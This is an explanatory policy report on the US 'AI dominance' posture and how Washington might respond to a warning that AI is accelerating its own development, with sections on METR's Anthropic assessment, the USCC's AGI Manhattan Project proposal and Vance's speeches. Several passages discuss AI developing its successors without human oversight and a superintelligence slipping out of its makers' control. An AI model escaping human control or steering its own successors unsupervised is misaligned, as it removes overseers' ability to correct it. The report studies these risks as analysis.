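# The United States government's AI dominance posture, 2024–2026, and what it predicts about a warning of self-accelerating AI

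## What is the dominance posture, and what kind of warning would test it?

From late 2024 the United States government and its advisers increasingly described artificial intelligence (AI) as a race, usually against China. The dominance posture is their declared aim that the United States should lead the world in AI and stay ahead, and that officials should judge safety measures partly by whether they would make the country lose its lead. The word "dominance" is official; in *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a hearing briefing, staff of the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee described the three pillars of President Trump's July 2025 AI strategy as a way to advance "American dominance in AI".

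The fairly simple goal of staying ahead becomes harder if AI, rather than people, starts to set the pace of AI research. Self-accelerating AI does enough of the work of AI research to make AI progress faster, a process researchers also call recursive self-improvement, or RSI. In the extreme case, an intelligence explosion, each improvement brings the next one sooner and capability rises very fast. A warning here means a credible report to the government that AI is self-accelerating or is about to be. Such a warning would give Washington a reason to hurry, since whoever reaches self-accelerating AI first may keep the lead, and a reason to stop, since the result may be impossible to control.

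Whether a report of recursive self-improvement (RSI) would be news depends on how the term is defined. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) applies it to any process by which AI speeds up the development of later AI, which has arguably begun. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reserves it for a system that designs and builds its own successor with no human involved, which no laboratory has claimed to have. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) locates the self-improvement loop in a whole research system of people, models and procedures, and adds a delay between an improvement in AI and the better research that results. If the delay is long, the loop could already be strong before anyone saw progress speed up.

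### How far has self-acceleration gone?

In September 2026 Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research work, as rated by its own models. It also reported no sustained doubling in its pace of progress, a finding that held for about two months.

On 5 November METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, published the results of eleven weeks' work inside Anthropic. Its researchers reviewed benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, data on computing power and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times. The figure on Anthropic's own index of benchmark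 scores was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

These numbers are less certain than the headlines suggested. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check. METR also acknowledged that the earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would make the later one look faster by comparison. In informal polls, Anthropic employees said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and a speed-up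 for one person doesn't mean an equal speed-up for the company.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check it. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and would have given others a roadmap for going faster, but he accepted that redacting them made METR's work harder to verify.

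On 10 November, Anthropic declared in an amended prospectus for its stock-market flotation that it had met the threshold for dramatic acceleration in its own safety policy. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner 2026), a newsletter piece that lists a bot as second author, gives the wording. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra 2026) explains that the threshold has two parts. The company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the increase must plausibly come from AI automating that research. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thought on 6 November that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic based its determination on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on its current models. A day before the declaration,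 it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, fell short, though it called that judgement uncertain.

OpenAI's figures support the same conclusion, though its agents leave more of the work to people. Between March and October 2026, the estimated share of research tasks that its agents finished unaided rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The agents were good at monitoring training runs (79%) and poor at writing the code that serves models to users (25%). OpenAI still describes humans as central to the work.

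None of this amounts to an intelligence explosion, and a doubling of pace need not lead to one. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models AI progress as a set of feedback loops and finds that acceleration depends on the product of the elasticities around each loop. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. Suppose, using invented numbers for a single loop, that models that are 10% more capable make research 5% more productive (an elasticity of 0.5), and that this extra productivity makes models 4% more capable (0.8). The product is 0.4, so an initial 10% gain in capability leads to a further gain of 4%, then 1.6%, and so on, for a total of about 17%. If the product were above 1, each gain would be larger than the last, and progress would keep accelerating without any further outside boost.

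Cunningham and colleagues made a rough calculation from existing data and judged that the loops were not yet strong enough to sustain themselves, though they seemed to be strengthening. Their estimate predates METR's report, and Cunningham works at METR. The two results are compatible, because AI can speed up research a good deal without the loop sustaining itself. Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow capabilities from broad ones, since AI might get better at the benchmarks of AI research without getting better at most other valuable work. METR's evidence is mostly about narrow capabilities.

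Commentators have read the same report differently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that a naive extrapolation puts full RSI less than a year away. In Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity objects that fear of RSI is leading to policies that treat any use of AI to improve AI as a disease, although the field has long done this. The writer still thinks it is a bad idea to let AI control the development of its successors without practical human oversight, and supports laws against it. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how close the strong form is, and much less about whether a government should care if it arrived.

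### Who could give the warning?

A laboratory would probably know first. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* observes that most of what the public knows about AI's risks comes from the companies developing it, and that the Trump administration has encouraged them to police themselves. But a laboratory can be slow to notice. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, Anthropic admitted in its prospectus that it had not always recognised past accelerations at once and might miss future ones. METR's second paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), supports this. It agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning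 threshold, almost four months before the November declaration.

Anthropic made that declaration in a filing with a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, but wrote it for people deciding whether to buy shares. Companies are liable for misleading investors, which makes the statement more credible, but the same liability leads lawyers to disclose every risk they can think of. An official could therefore read the document as a warning or as boilerplate.

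Outside scientists have less to gain or lose from a stock market listing, but they also have less access. They include METR and individuals such as Paul Christiano, who was head of safety at the government's AI testing centre until 2026 and still advises it. In the lectures collected in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he argued that AI would soon start automating AI research. His was one of several such warnings that year, and Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* traces how the September ones brought self-improving AI into public debate.

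That testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Commerce Department, could also issue a warning itself. It examines models under voluntary agreements with their developers, so its access depends on what they allow. Britain offers an example of how a testing body's research can lead to such a warning. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee of a "dangerous tipping point", relying on research by the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute had measured how fast the length of cyber tasks that AI can complete alone was growing. This measurement is evidence of rapid progress, but only indirect evidence that AI is causing it.

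A warning from an intelligence agency would most likely concern a foreign AI project. According to the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's summary, the AI Action Plan recommends that the intelligence community and several other bodies gather intelligence on advanced foreign AI projects. A report that a Chinese laboratory had reached self-acceleration would test the dominance posture in the opposite way to a report about Anthropic. It would look like evidence that the US lead was shrinking, and the posture already includes a response to that.

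### Cheap talk and costly signals

To predict from officials' statements how they would respond to a warning, we need to know how far those statements can be trusted. Someone who tells friends that he will run a marathon in spring is engaging in cheap talk, a statement that risks little for the speaker, whether or not it is sincere. If he pays a large nonrefundable entry fee, or publicly promises to give up a month's wages if he doesn't start, he sends a costly signal, an act or commitment that someone with other intentions would be unlikely to make because of what they would lose.

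The fee and the promise are examples of two kinds of signal that the political scientist James Fearon gave their standard names in a 1997 article on how states signal their foreign policy interests. Paying the fee is what he called sinking costs, because the money is gone whether or not the man runs. A government does the same when it mobilises troops. Making the promise is tying hands, because he faces a penalty only if he backs out, just as a leader who makes a public commitment faces voters' objections only if the leader breaks it. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and on average they do better by tying their hands, even though doing so carries a higher risk of war. Fearon noted that real leaders do sometimes bluff, which the model doesn't explain.

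A president risks little at the time by giving a speech about winning the AI race. The speech can constrain him later if slowing down after promising victory would hurt him politically. How much it would hurt him is uncertain, because he promised to lead, not to move at a particular speed, and he could present a pause as a way of protecting the lead. Federal money and computing power already spent on a programme cannot be recovered. Spending them shows that the government was serious at the time, but it is weaker evidence of what the government would do after learning something alarming.

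### Which documents bind anyone?

The signals also differ in legal force. Advisory reports have the least, because they oblige nobody to act. The US–China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), for instance, is a bipartisan body that can only advise Congress. In a speech, the speaker puts their reputation behind a position. A voluntary accord goes a little further because companies sign specific promises, though no court will enforce them. An agency statement is narrower and firmer. A cabinet secretary can use one to redirect an office's staff, but can redirect them again the following year.

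An executive order binds the whole executive branch. Presidents can issue one without Congress, so the next president can quickly cancel it. A statute must pass both chambers, binds companies as well as agencies, and stays in force until Congress repeals it or a court strikes it down. This ranking is a better guide to how hard a position would be to reverse than to how sincerely anyone holds it. A vice president's unscripted remark may reveal more about a future decision than a statute written for some other purpose.

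### What was already there under Biden

The US government sought to lead in AI before it adopted the dominance posture. In a law that took effect in January 2021, Congress directed the White House science office to support continued American leadership in AI research. President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023, best known for its safety rules, also named American leadership among its aims. It differed by using the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to require developers of the largest models to report to the government on their training runs and safety test results. The reporting threshold for most models was 10²⁶ computing operations.

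Biden's national security memorandum of 24 October 2024 had "leadership" in its title. He told defence and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster, and set out to secure the chips, energy and foreign talent that the US lead depended on. He also asked the AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models (the most capable of their time) before release. The dangers to test for included a model's ability to automate the development of other dangerous models. This is close to what a warning of self-accelerating AI would describe, and it appeared in a presidential document two years before Anthropic's filing.

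Trump revoked the 2023 order on his first day back in office, ending the only requirement that laboratories tell Washington about their largest models. Three days later he signed an order that made global AI "dominance" the stated policy, and officials began to treat safety rules as possible barriers to American success. Much else stayed the same. The testing centre survived under a new name, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told it to keep evaluating models for national security risks, giving cyber attacks, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. The task list that the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee reproduces does not mention automated AI research. Controls on chip exports, which Biden had introduced in 2022, also remained part of the declared strategy.

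| Date | Signal | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | Biden requires developers of the largest models to report safety tests | Executive order |
| 24 October 2024 | Biden directs security agencies to adopt AI and protect the American lead | National security memorandum |
| 19 November 2024 | The USCC recommends a Manhattan Project for artificial general intelligence (AGI) | Advisory report |
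| 20 January 2025 | Trump revokes Biden's 2023 order | Executive order |
| 23 January 2025 | Trump makes global AI dominance the stated policy | Executive order |
| 11 February 2025 | Vice President Vance addresses the AI summit in Paris | Speech |
| 3 June 2025 | Lutnick renames the AI Safety Institute as CAISI | Agency statement |
| 23 July 2025 | The White House publishes the AI Action Plan | Strategy, with three executive orders |
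| 24 November 2025 | Trump launches the Genesis Mission for AI in science | Executive order |
| 8 December 2025 | Trump says he will let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China | Presidential statement |
| September 2026 | Trump disagrees with AI company heads who call for a slowdown | Presidential statements |
| 29 September 2026 | Six companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Voluntary accord |
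| 4 October 2026 | Trump announces the Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, Director of National Intelligence | Presidential announcement |

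## What did a congressional commission mean by a Manhattan Project for AGI, and what came of it?

On 19 November 2024, two weeks after the presidential election, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) sent Congress its annual advice on China. The top recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was that Congress establish and fund "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI).

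The commission defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than" people in every cognitive domain, and added that these would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A system that only equalled people at everything would meet the first standard but not the second, so the programme's managers could not tell from this definition when they had finished.

The commissioners named two actions for Congress. One was to give the executive branch broad authority and funding to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. Agencies can usually commit only money that Congress has already appropriated, often a year at a time, which is a poor basis for building a data centre. Under a multiyear contract, the government promises to keep buying and normally owes a cancellation payment if it stops. Such contracts would have been a costly signal of the kind that ties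 hands, and would also have made it more expensive to halt the programme after a warning.

The other action was to have the secretary of defense give a "DX Rating" to "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem". The recommendation contains no safety conditions and does not specify who should test the system, how to control it, or what would justify stopping.

### How does a DX rating work?

The rating is part of the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, a set of Commerce Department rules that give defence orders priority. The rules rest on the Defense Production Act, which Biden used to make laboratories report on their largest training runs. A DO rating puts an order ahead of ordinary commercial orders, and a DX rating puts it ahead of DO orders as well. Only the secretary or deputy secretary of defense can grant a DX rating, and they reserve it for a few programmes of the highest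 priority. Robert Gates granted one in 2007 for mine-resistant vehicles, when roadside bombs were killing American soldiers in Iraq.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an American manufacturer can build 8,000 AI servers by 1 June. It has promised 6,000 to a cloud company under an unrated order and 2,000 to the Air Force under a DO-rated order. A contractor on the AGI programme then wants 5,000.

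1. The contractor signs an order that states the DX rating and the delivery date.
2. The manufacturer has ten working days to reply. If it normally sells such servers it has to accept, on the terms it would offer anyone else. A full order book is no excuse, unless earlier DX orders fill it.
3. The manufacturer redoes its schedule. The AGI programme gets its 5,000 servers and the Air Force its 2,000. The cloud company gets 1,000 on time and waits for the other 5,000.
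4. The manufacturer uses the same DX rating to order the memory, power supplies and other parts that those 5,000 servers need. Its suppliers rearrange their own schedules, and so on down the chain.
5. The cloud company cannot claim damages for the delay, because the law protects suppliers who obey a rating.

A DX rating therefore changes the order in which suppliers fill orders, but adds no money or factories. It also has no legal force over suppliers abroad, and most of the world's advanced AI chips are made in Taiwan. The programme would have gone to the front of American queues for servers, transformers and generators, but its supply of chips would have been much less certain. The rating is also powerful mainly because so few programmes have it. The phrase "artificial intelligence ecosystem" could extend it to thousands of orders, which would then compete with one another, and suppliers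 would have to rank them by delivery date.

### How much support did the proposal have?

Leaders of both parties in Congress appoint the commissioners, and all 12 voted to approve the report. This gave the proposal some bipartisan backing, though a commissioner who disliked the AGI programme could still have voted for the report, which contained 32 recommendations on subjects as different as duty-free parcels and humanoid robots. The commissioners also listed the programme first among the ten recommendations they considered most important, which is better evidence that they supported it.

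Digital Watch's *Congressional panel pushes for AI investment to counter China* pointed out that the commission offered no specific funding plan. The original Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion at the time, or roughly $30 billion in today's money, and employed more than 100,000 people. The commission could easily ask for something similar without giving a figure because, as an advisory body, it would not have to find the money.

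Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who brought the idea to his colleagues, told Axios in early 2025 that the government would have to work through contracts with AI companies, and that the commission had left the details to the executive branch. He noted that the Apollo programme and the Manhattan Project had relied on industry too. They did, but in the 1940s the Army ran the work and the government owned the bomb. Kuiken did not say who would own AGI. Another commissioner, Jacob Helberg, gave an even more modest example of what the partnership might involve. He suggested faster permits for data centres, according to a Reuters story carried by the Indian outlet ThePrint.

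### Was China racing to AGI?

Helberg also told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI and that the United States had to take this very seriously. At the time he advised the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI software to the American military, and he has since become an under secretary of state. His claim matters a great deal to the proposal because, if China was not racing, the United States would have been starting the race.

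The commission's own findings support a weaker claim. In its chapter on emerging technologies, the USCC found that China was advancing rapidly in AI, but with "mixed success" across the key areas of competition. The United States and its partners led in advanced chips. The United States also led in total computing power and AI models, while each country had some advantages in data. The commissioners described Chinese work on drones, data processing, military decision-making and what they called cognitive warfare. None of this work requires AGI or shows that Beijing had decided to build it.

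Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist, made this criticism on the day the report came out. He found only a handful of references to AGI in its 793 pages, all in passages recommending that the United States race to build it. China's best-known AI plan, from 2017, aims for world leadership by 2030, but Lovely observed that its targets for the size of the industry suggested ordinary industrial growth. He also listed technical mistakes. The report refers several times to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and describes the company OpenAI as a closed model. He compared the episode with the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles than the United States, though it turned out to have four while the United States had dozens.

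The mistakes are embarrassing, but they prove little about China. A commissioner can confuse a chatbot with the model behind it and still be right that AGI would change the balance of power. A plan from 2017 is also weak evidence of what Chinese leaders privately wanted in 2024, after ChatGPT had changed most people's expectations. And the commission receives classified briefings, some of which feed into a secret annex, so its members may have known more than they published. Lovely's criticism is still serious in one respect, which is that the commissioners asked for a national emergency programme without giving the public any evidence of an emergency.

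Kuiken's defence was that the country shouldn't wait for such evidence. He told Axios that he had urged his colleagues to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time, and not to rely on the intelligence agencies to notice. His advice seemed prudent because the Chinese company DeepSeek had recently released a model surprisingly close to the best American ones. But officials who always assume that China is ahead of what they can see could never conclude from an intelligence report that it is safe to slow down.

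Later evidence has mostly gone against the idea that the Chinese government is racing to AGI. In *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D* (2026), the Brookings Institution's China specialist told a House committee in April that AGI was not the goal of Chinese policymakers. He said they wanted to use AI as a powerful tool and were building up everything from chips to applications. The commission's own researchers described something similar in *Two Loops* (2026), a USCC working paper from March. It traces how Chinese factories that use open AI models generate industrial data, which can then improve the AI. The researchers warned that this loop depends less and less on the most advanced hardware, so controls on the computing power used for training might not stop it.

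Chan was speaking of policymakers, however. Some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, say they are aiming for AGI. A Chinese laboratory could therefore reach self-accelerating AI without Beijing ordering a race, much as American laboratories have got this far without a Manhattan Project.

### Would such a race defeat itself?

*The Manhattan Trap*, a paper Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman posted soon after the report, argues that if the commissioners were right about the stakes, the race would defeat itself. It starts from two assumptions that people who want to race are likely to share: that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, would give the country that owned it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational enough to understand this.

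They derive three dangers from this. First, if Chinese leaders believe that the United States is about to gain a decisive advantage, they have a reason to sabotage or attack the programme before it succeeds, even at the risk of war. Second, a system that could defeat a great power's armed forces would also be very hard for its makers to control, and a race gives them less time to learn how. Third, whoever commanded the system inside the United States could use it against courts, Congress and voters, and so destroy the democracy that the race was meant to protect.

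Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two governments face a trust dilemma, in which each would prefer joint restraint to winning alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. As an invented example, joint restraint might be worth 3 to the United States, racing alone 2, a race by both countries 1, and holding back while China races 0. If *p* is the probability that China holds back, restraint is worth 3*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1. Restraint is therefore better whenever *p* is above one half. If racing alone were worth 4 instead, as in a prisoner's dilemma, racing would be worth 3*p* + 1 on average. That is always more than 3*p*, so the United States would do better by racing however much it trusted China.

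The argument therefore depends on whether winning alone is worse than joint restraint, which depends on how dangerous superintelligence is to the winner. Someone who thinks that the laboratories could control it, and that American institutions would survive it, will give racing alone a 4. Kuiken seems to hold this view. When Axios asked him about loss of control, he said that most people would rather the American government have this capability than the Chinese one. He accepted that there were risks along the way, but his answer didn't address whether anyone could control AGI.

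The paper's assumptions are also open to doubt. An advantage can be large without being decisive, and it may not last. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, four years after the United States, with the help of stolen designs. If superintelligence spread as quickly, the winner of the race would gain less, but its rivals would also have less reason to attack it in desperation. States have often tolerated a rival's progress rather than start a war over it, as the United States did with the Soviet bomb programme. If Chan is right about Chinese policymakers, the assumption that both governments understand the stakes looks doubtful too. In that case, an American crash programme might be what convinces them of the stakes.

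The best reply to Katzke and Futerman is that a lead gives a country time to make its systems safe. If the United States were two years ahead, it could use one of them for testing and still finish first, whereas a country level with its rival has no time to spare. A government programme could also guard its models against theft better than a company does. I find this reply persuasive only for a government that has decided in advance to use its lead for testing. The commission's proposal included no such plan, and the history of the Manhattan Project is discouraging. Its scientists began work because they feared a German bomb, but the project continued after American investigators had found, by late 1944, that Germany was nowhere near having one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos partly for that reason, but almost nobody else did.

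The case for racing and the dangers that Katzke and Futerman describe both depend on the prospect of a decisive advantage. A warning of self-accelerating AI would make that advantage more believable, and so would intensify the dispute.

### Did the commission repeat the proposal?

In 2025 the commission did not publicly repeat its proposal for a Manhattan Project for AGI. The USCC's *2025 Report to Congress* (2025), dated 18 November, contains 28 recommendations, which all 12 commissioners again approved. They called ten of these the most important. Nine of the ten are public, and none of those nine proposes an AGI programme. The tenth, on competition with China in advanced technology, is in a classified annex. It may include the proposal, although nothing in the public report suggests that it does.

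The commissioners now proposed another national effort, a "Quantum First" goal for 2030 with significant funding for quantum computers. Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025) led with this proposal. The commissioners' reasoning was close to Kuiken's on AGI. They presumed that China was racing to build quantum computers able to break codes and was probably hiding its best work, though unlike with AGI, they wrote that this was a presumption.

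By August 2026 the emphasis had moved to data. *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 观察者网 relaying a Reuters story, quotes Kuiken as calling a national data strategy the commission's most important recommendation. The commission argued in a report that month that the main American AI companies had largely used up the open internet as training material, while China was systematically collecting business, operational and physical-world data that can't be copied from websites.

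The USCC's next annual report, the *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), came out on 18 November 2026 and has a chapter on China's attempt to control the whole chain of AI technology, from silicon wafers to finished models. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) describes the main AI proposals among the report's 30 recommendations. The commissioners wanted independent security checks and expiring permits for Chinese open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download) in critical infrastructure and other sensitive uses. They also wanted companies that export advanced AI chips to China to prove that the sales would not use up manufacturing capacity the United States needs. None of the proposals Radio Free Asia describes is for an AGI programme. This is good evidence that the idea is no longer a priority, but weaker evidence that the commission has abandoned it, because the article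 does not cover all 30 recommendations.

The proposal faded while its supporters still led the commission. Randall Schriver, who had defended it to Axios alongside Kuiken, was chair by then, and Kuiken was vice chair. It likely faded because American companies were already racing to AGI with their own money, which left little for a government programme to add. The commission's research on China had also turned to other dangers. Its members seem to have changed their minds about what government should do, and there is no sign that they came to think AGI too dangerous to race for.

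### Did Congress pay for any of it?

Congress appears never to have created the programme or given AI a DX rating. The closest it came was in the budget law of July 2025, which gave the Energy Department $150 million to prepare scientific data for AI and begin work on "self-improving" AI models for science and engineering. That is about half a percent of what the Manhattan Project cost in today's money. "Self-improving" probably refers to models that get better as they learn from new scientific data, rather than to AI that builds its own successor. Still, Congress funded something under that name more than a year before Anthropic's declaration, and attached no special safeguards. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses in the midterm elections, so the commission's latest advice will go to a different majority.

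The White House took up the Manhattan Project comparison, but for speeding up science rather than building AGI. On 24 November 2025, six days after the commission had left AGI out of its public priorities, President Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, which he described as a national effort comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. The order required the Energy Department to combine the government's scientific data and supercomputers in one platform, train AI models on the data, and build AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research. The department had 270 days to show the platform working on at least one problem.

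| | Manhattan Project | The commission's AGI programme | Genesis Mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | An atomic bomb | AGI, before China | Faster scientific discovery with AI |
| Money | About $2 billion at the time | No figure | None in the order itself; the Energy Department announced about $320 million in December 2025 |
| Control | The Army, in secret | The executive branch, through contracts with companies | The Energy Department and its national laboratories, with companies as partners |
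| Finished when | The bomb works | Unclear from the definition | No fixed end; the department hopes to double research productivity within ten years |

An executive order cannot appropriate money, so this one depends on what Congress provides. The sums so far suggest a serious research programme, far short of a wartime mobilisation. Genesis is also more open than the Manhattan Project was, with published goals and a long list of company partners, though the order requires security checks on the people and data involved.

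Genesis could still contribute to self-accelerating AI. Semiconductors are among the order's priority fields, and better chips would make AI research faster. Agents that automate work in a physics laboratory may also be useful to people who build AI. But these would be side effects, since the order doesn't aim at AGI or mention it. The budget is a better first guide to Washington's behaviour than the phrase "Manhattan Project", which a commission with no power used for AGI and a president used for science on a fairly small budget.

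### Is anyone in government planning for AGI?

In the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which Trump signed on 18 December 2025, Congress ordered the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead it together. The committee must prepare a policy for AI more advanced than anything that existed when the law passed, expressly including systems that approach or achieve AGI. It must also study where the technology is heading, follow what rival countries are doing, and work out how the armed forces could adopt such systems while managing the risks and keeping oversight of them.

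The committee is much less dramatic than the commission's proposal, but more relevant to how the government might handle a warning. It has a legal duty to look ahead, and its leaders are senior enough to take a warning to the secretary of defense or the president. Unlike the commission, Congress included risk in the instructions from the start. But the mandate covers what the Defense Department should do with advanced AI. It gives the committee no authority over private laboratories, so the committee could not order one to slow down. If its military leaders hear that AI has begun to improve itself, they may think first about how to get it before anyone else does.

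It is unclear whether the committee has met. Its report to Congress is due by 31 January 2027, and the committee expires at the end of that year. If Anthropic's account of its progress is right, much of what Congress asked the committee to foresee may happen before it finishes the report.

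## What has Vice President Vance said about AI safety and about pausing?

A warning that reached the White House would probably reach Vice President JD Vance, a former venture capitalist. He has spoken about AI safety several times and answered a direct question about pausing. He cannot order a pause, but his views matter because he advises the president and could succeed him.

### What did he say in Paris?

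On 11 February 2025, three weeks after taking office, Vance addressed the AI Action Summit in Paris. It was the third in a series of international meetings that Britain had started in 2023 as the AI Safety Summit. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), he began by saying that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety, the summit's original title.

He then made four main points. First, he said American AI would remain the world's "gold standard" and the United States would be the partner of choice for countries and businesses adopting it. Second, he warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. Third, he said AI had to stay free of ideological bias and nobody should turn American AI into a tool for censorship. Fourth, he said the administration would keep AI on a path that created jobs for American workers.

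In the best-known line of the speech, Vance said the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety" but by building power plants and chip factories. He had just complained that some allies were losing their industry and driving reliable power off their grids. He was arguing mainly about what to build, though he chose safety as the contrast. Near the end he added that this didn't mean "all concerns about safety go out the window, but focus matters". He did not say which concerns should stay or name any safety rule he would keep.

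The rest of the speech gives a better idea of which dangers he took seriously.

| Risk | Vance's view in Paris | His remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile states steal or misuse AI | Serious, and already happening in surveillance, propaganda and military intelligence | Protect AI and chips together with allies |
| AI spreads bias or censors people | Serious; he cited image generators that drew George Washington as black | Keep American AI free of ideology |
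| A few large companies dominate AI | Serious, especially if they control what users can say | Treat large and small developers alike |
| AI replaces workers | Dismissed; AI "will never replace human beings" | Train workers and consult them on policy |
| People spread misinformation online | Dismissed as a reason for governments to restrict opinions | Oppose European rules on content |
| People lose control of AI | No mention | None |

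Vance also said nothing about AGI or about AI that speeds up its own development. His closing story suggests why the speech left out loss of control. The day before, he had held a sword that belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, the French officer who fought in the American Revolution. He said such weapons are dangerous in the wrong hands and "incredible tools for liberty and prosperity in the right hands", and then compared AI to them. If AI is like a sword, the main question is who holds it, and the answer to danger is to make sure that Americans do. The comparison covers theft and misuse well, but because a sword never acts on its own, it leaves out the possibility that the right people have AI and cannot control it.

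### Why did the United States not sign the declaration?

About 60 countries, including China, signed the summit's closing declaration, which called for AI to be inclusive, sustainable and safe. Deseret News (2025), citing Reuters, reported that Vance refused to sign it. The US government appears to have given no formal reason, but Vance's speech suggests an obvious one. He asked for a system of international rules that helps AI grow "rather than strangles it", and warned the audience against partnerships with authoritarian governments.

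Britain also declined to sign, but explained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not do enough about the harder questions of national security. Since a country could refuse the declaration for being too weak on danger, the missing American signature is poor evidence of indifference to safety. The declaration was not binding, so signing it would not have shown much either. The first summit, in 2023, is a more informative comparison. There the United States, alongside China, signed a statement that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm and that people might have trouble controlling them. Vance never withdrew that signature or mentioned it.

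### How did supporters and critics read the speech?

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, welcomed the speech on the day he gave it. Its *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* describes the speech as a rejection of the precautionary principle in favour of "permissionless innovation". The precautionary principle requires developers to show that a technology is safe before they use it, while permissionless innovation lets them go ahead until somebody else shows that it does serious harm. Richards (2025), at the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, praised Vance for moving the discussion away from treating AI as inherently a safety issue. Neither organisation took the speech as a promise to ignore danger, and Hodges (2025), in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*, approvingly quoted his line about safety concerns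 not going out of the window.

Less friendly coverage, such as GZERO Media's *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (2025), pointed out that he had ranked regulation and international agreements below innovation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the summit as a whole a missed opportunity and asked for more urgency about how fast AI was advancing, but he didn't criticise Vance by name.

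Reason's *Kelsey Piper* (2025) presents the speech as almost the exact opposite of one that Vance's predecessor, Kamala Harris, gave in London in November 2023, which slightly overstates a real difference. Harris warned that AI could help people make cyber attacks and biological weapons on a scale that endangered humanity. But she also spent much of her time on smaller harms, such as an old man losing his health insurance because of a faulty algorithm, and she denied that governments had to choose between protecting the public and encouraging innovation. She and Vance differed most over companies. Harris thought that companies would put profit first without strong government oversight, while Vance thought that the oversight was the bigger threat.

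R Street's reading has the clearest consequence for a warning, because permissionless innovation puts the burden of proof on whoever gives the warning. This works well for technologies that fail visibly and gradually, since regulators can step in after the first accidents, but badly for self-accelerating AI, where the evidence is ambiguous at first and may become clear too late. METR's report on Anthropic left enough uncertainty that an official who wanted proof of harm before acting could easily set the report aside.

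### Could the government pause if AI got out of control?

Three months after Paris, Ross Douthat, a conservative columnist at the *New York Times*, asked Vance this question in the podcast episode *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies* (Douthat, 2025). They met in Rome, at the US embassy to the Vatican. Douthat writes that Vance had just come from a private audience with Pope Leo XIV.

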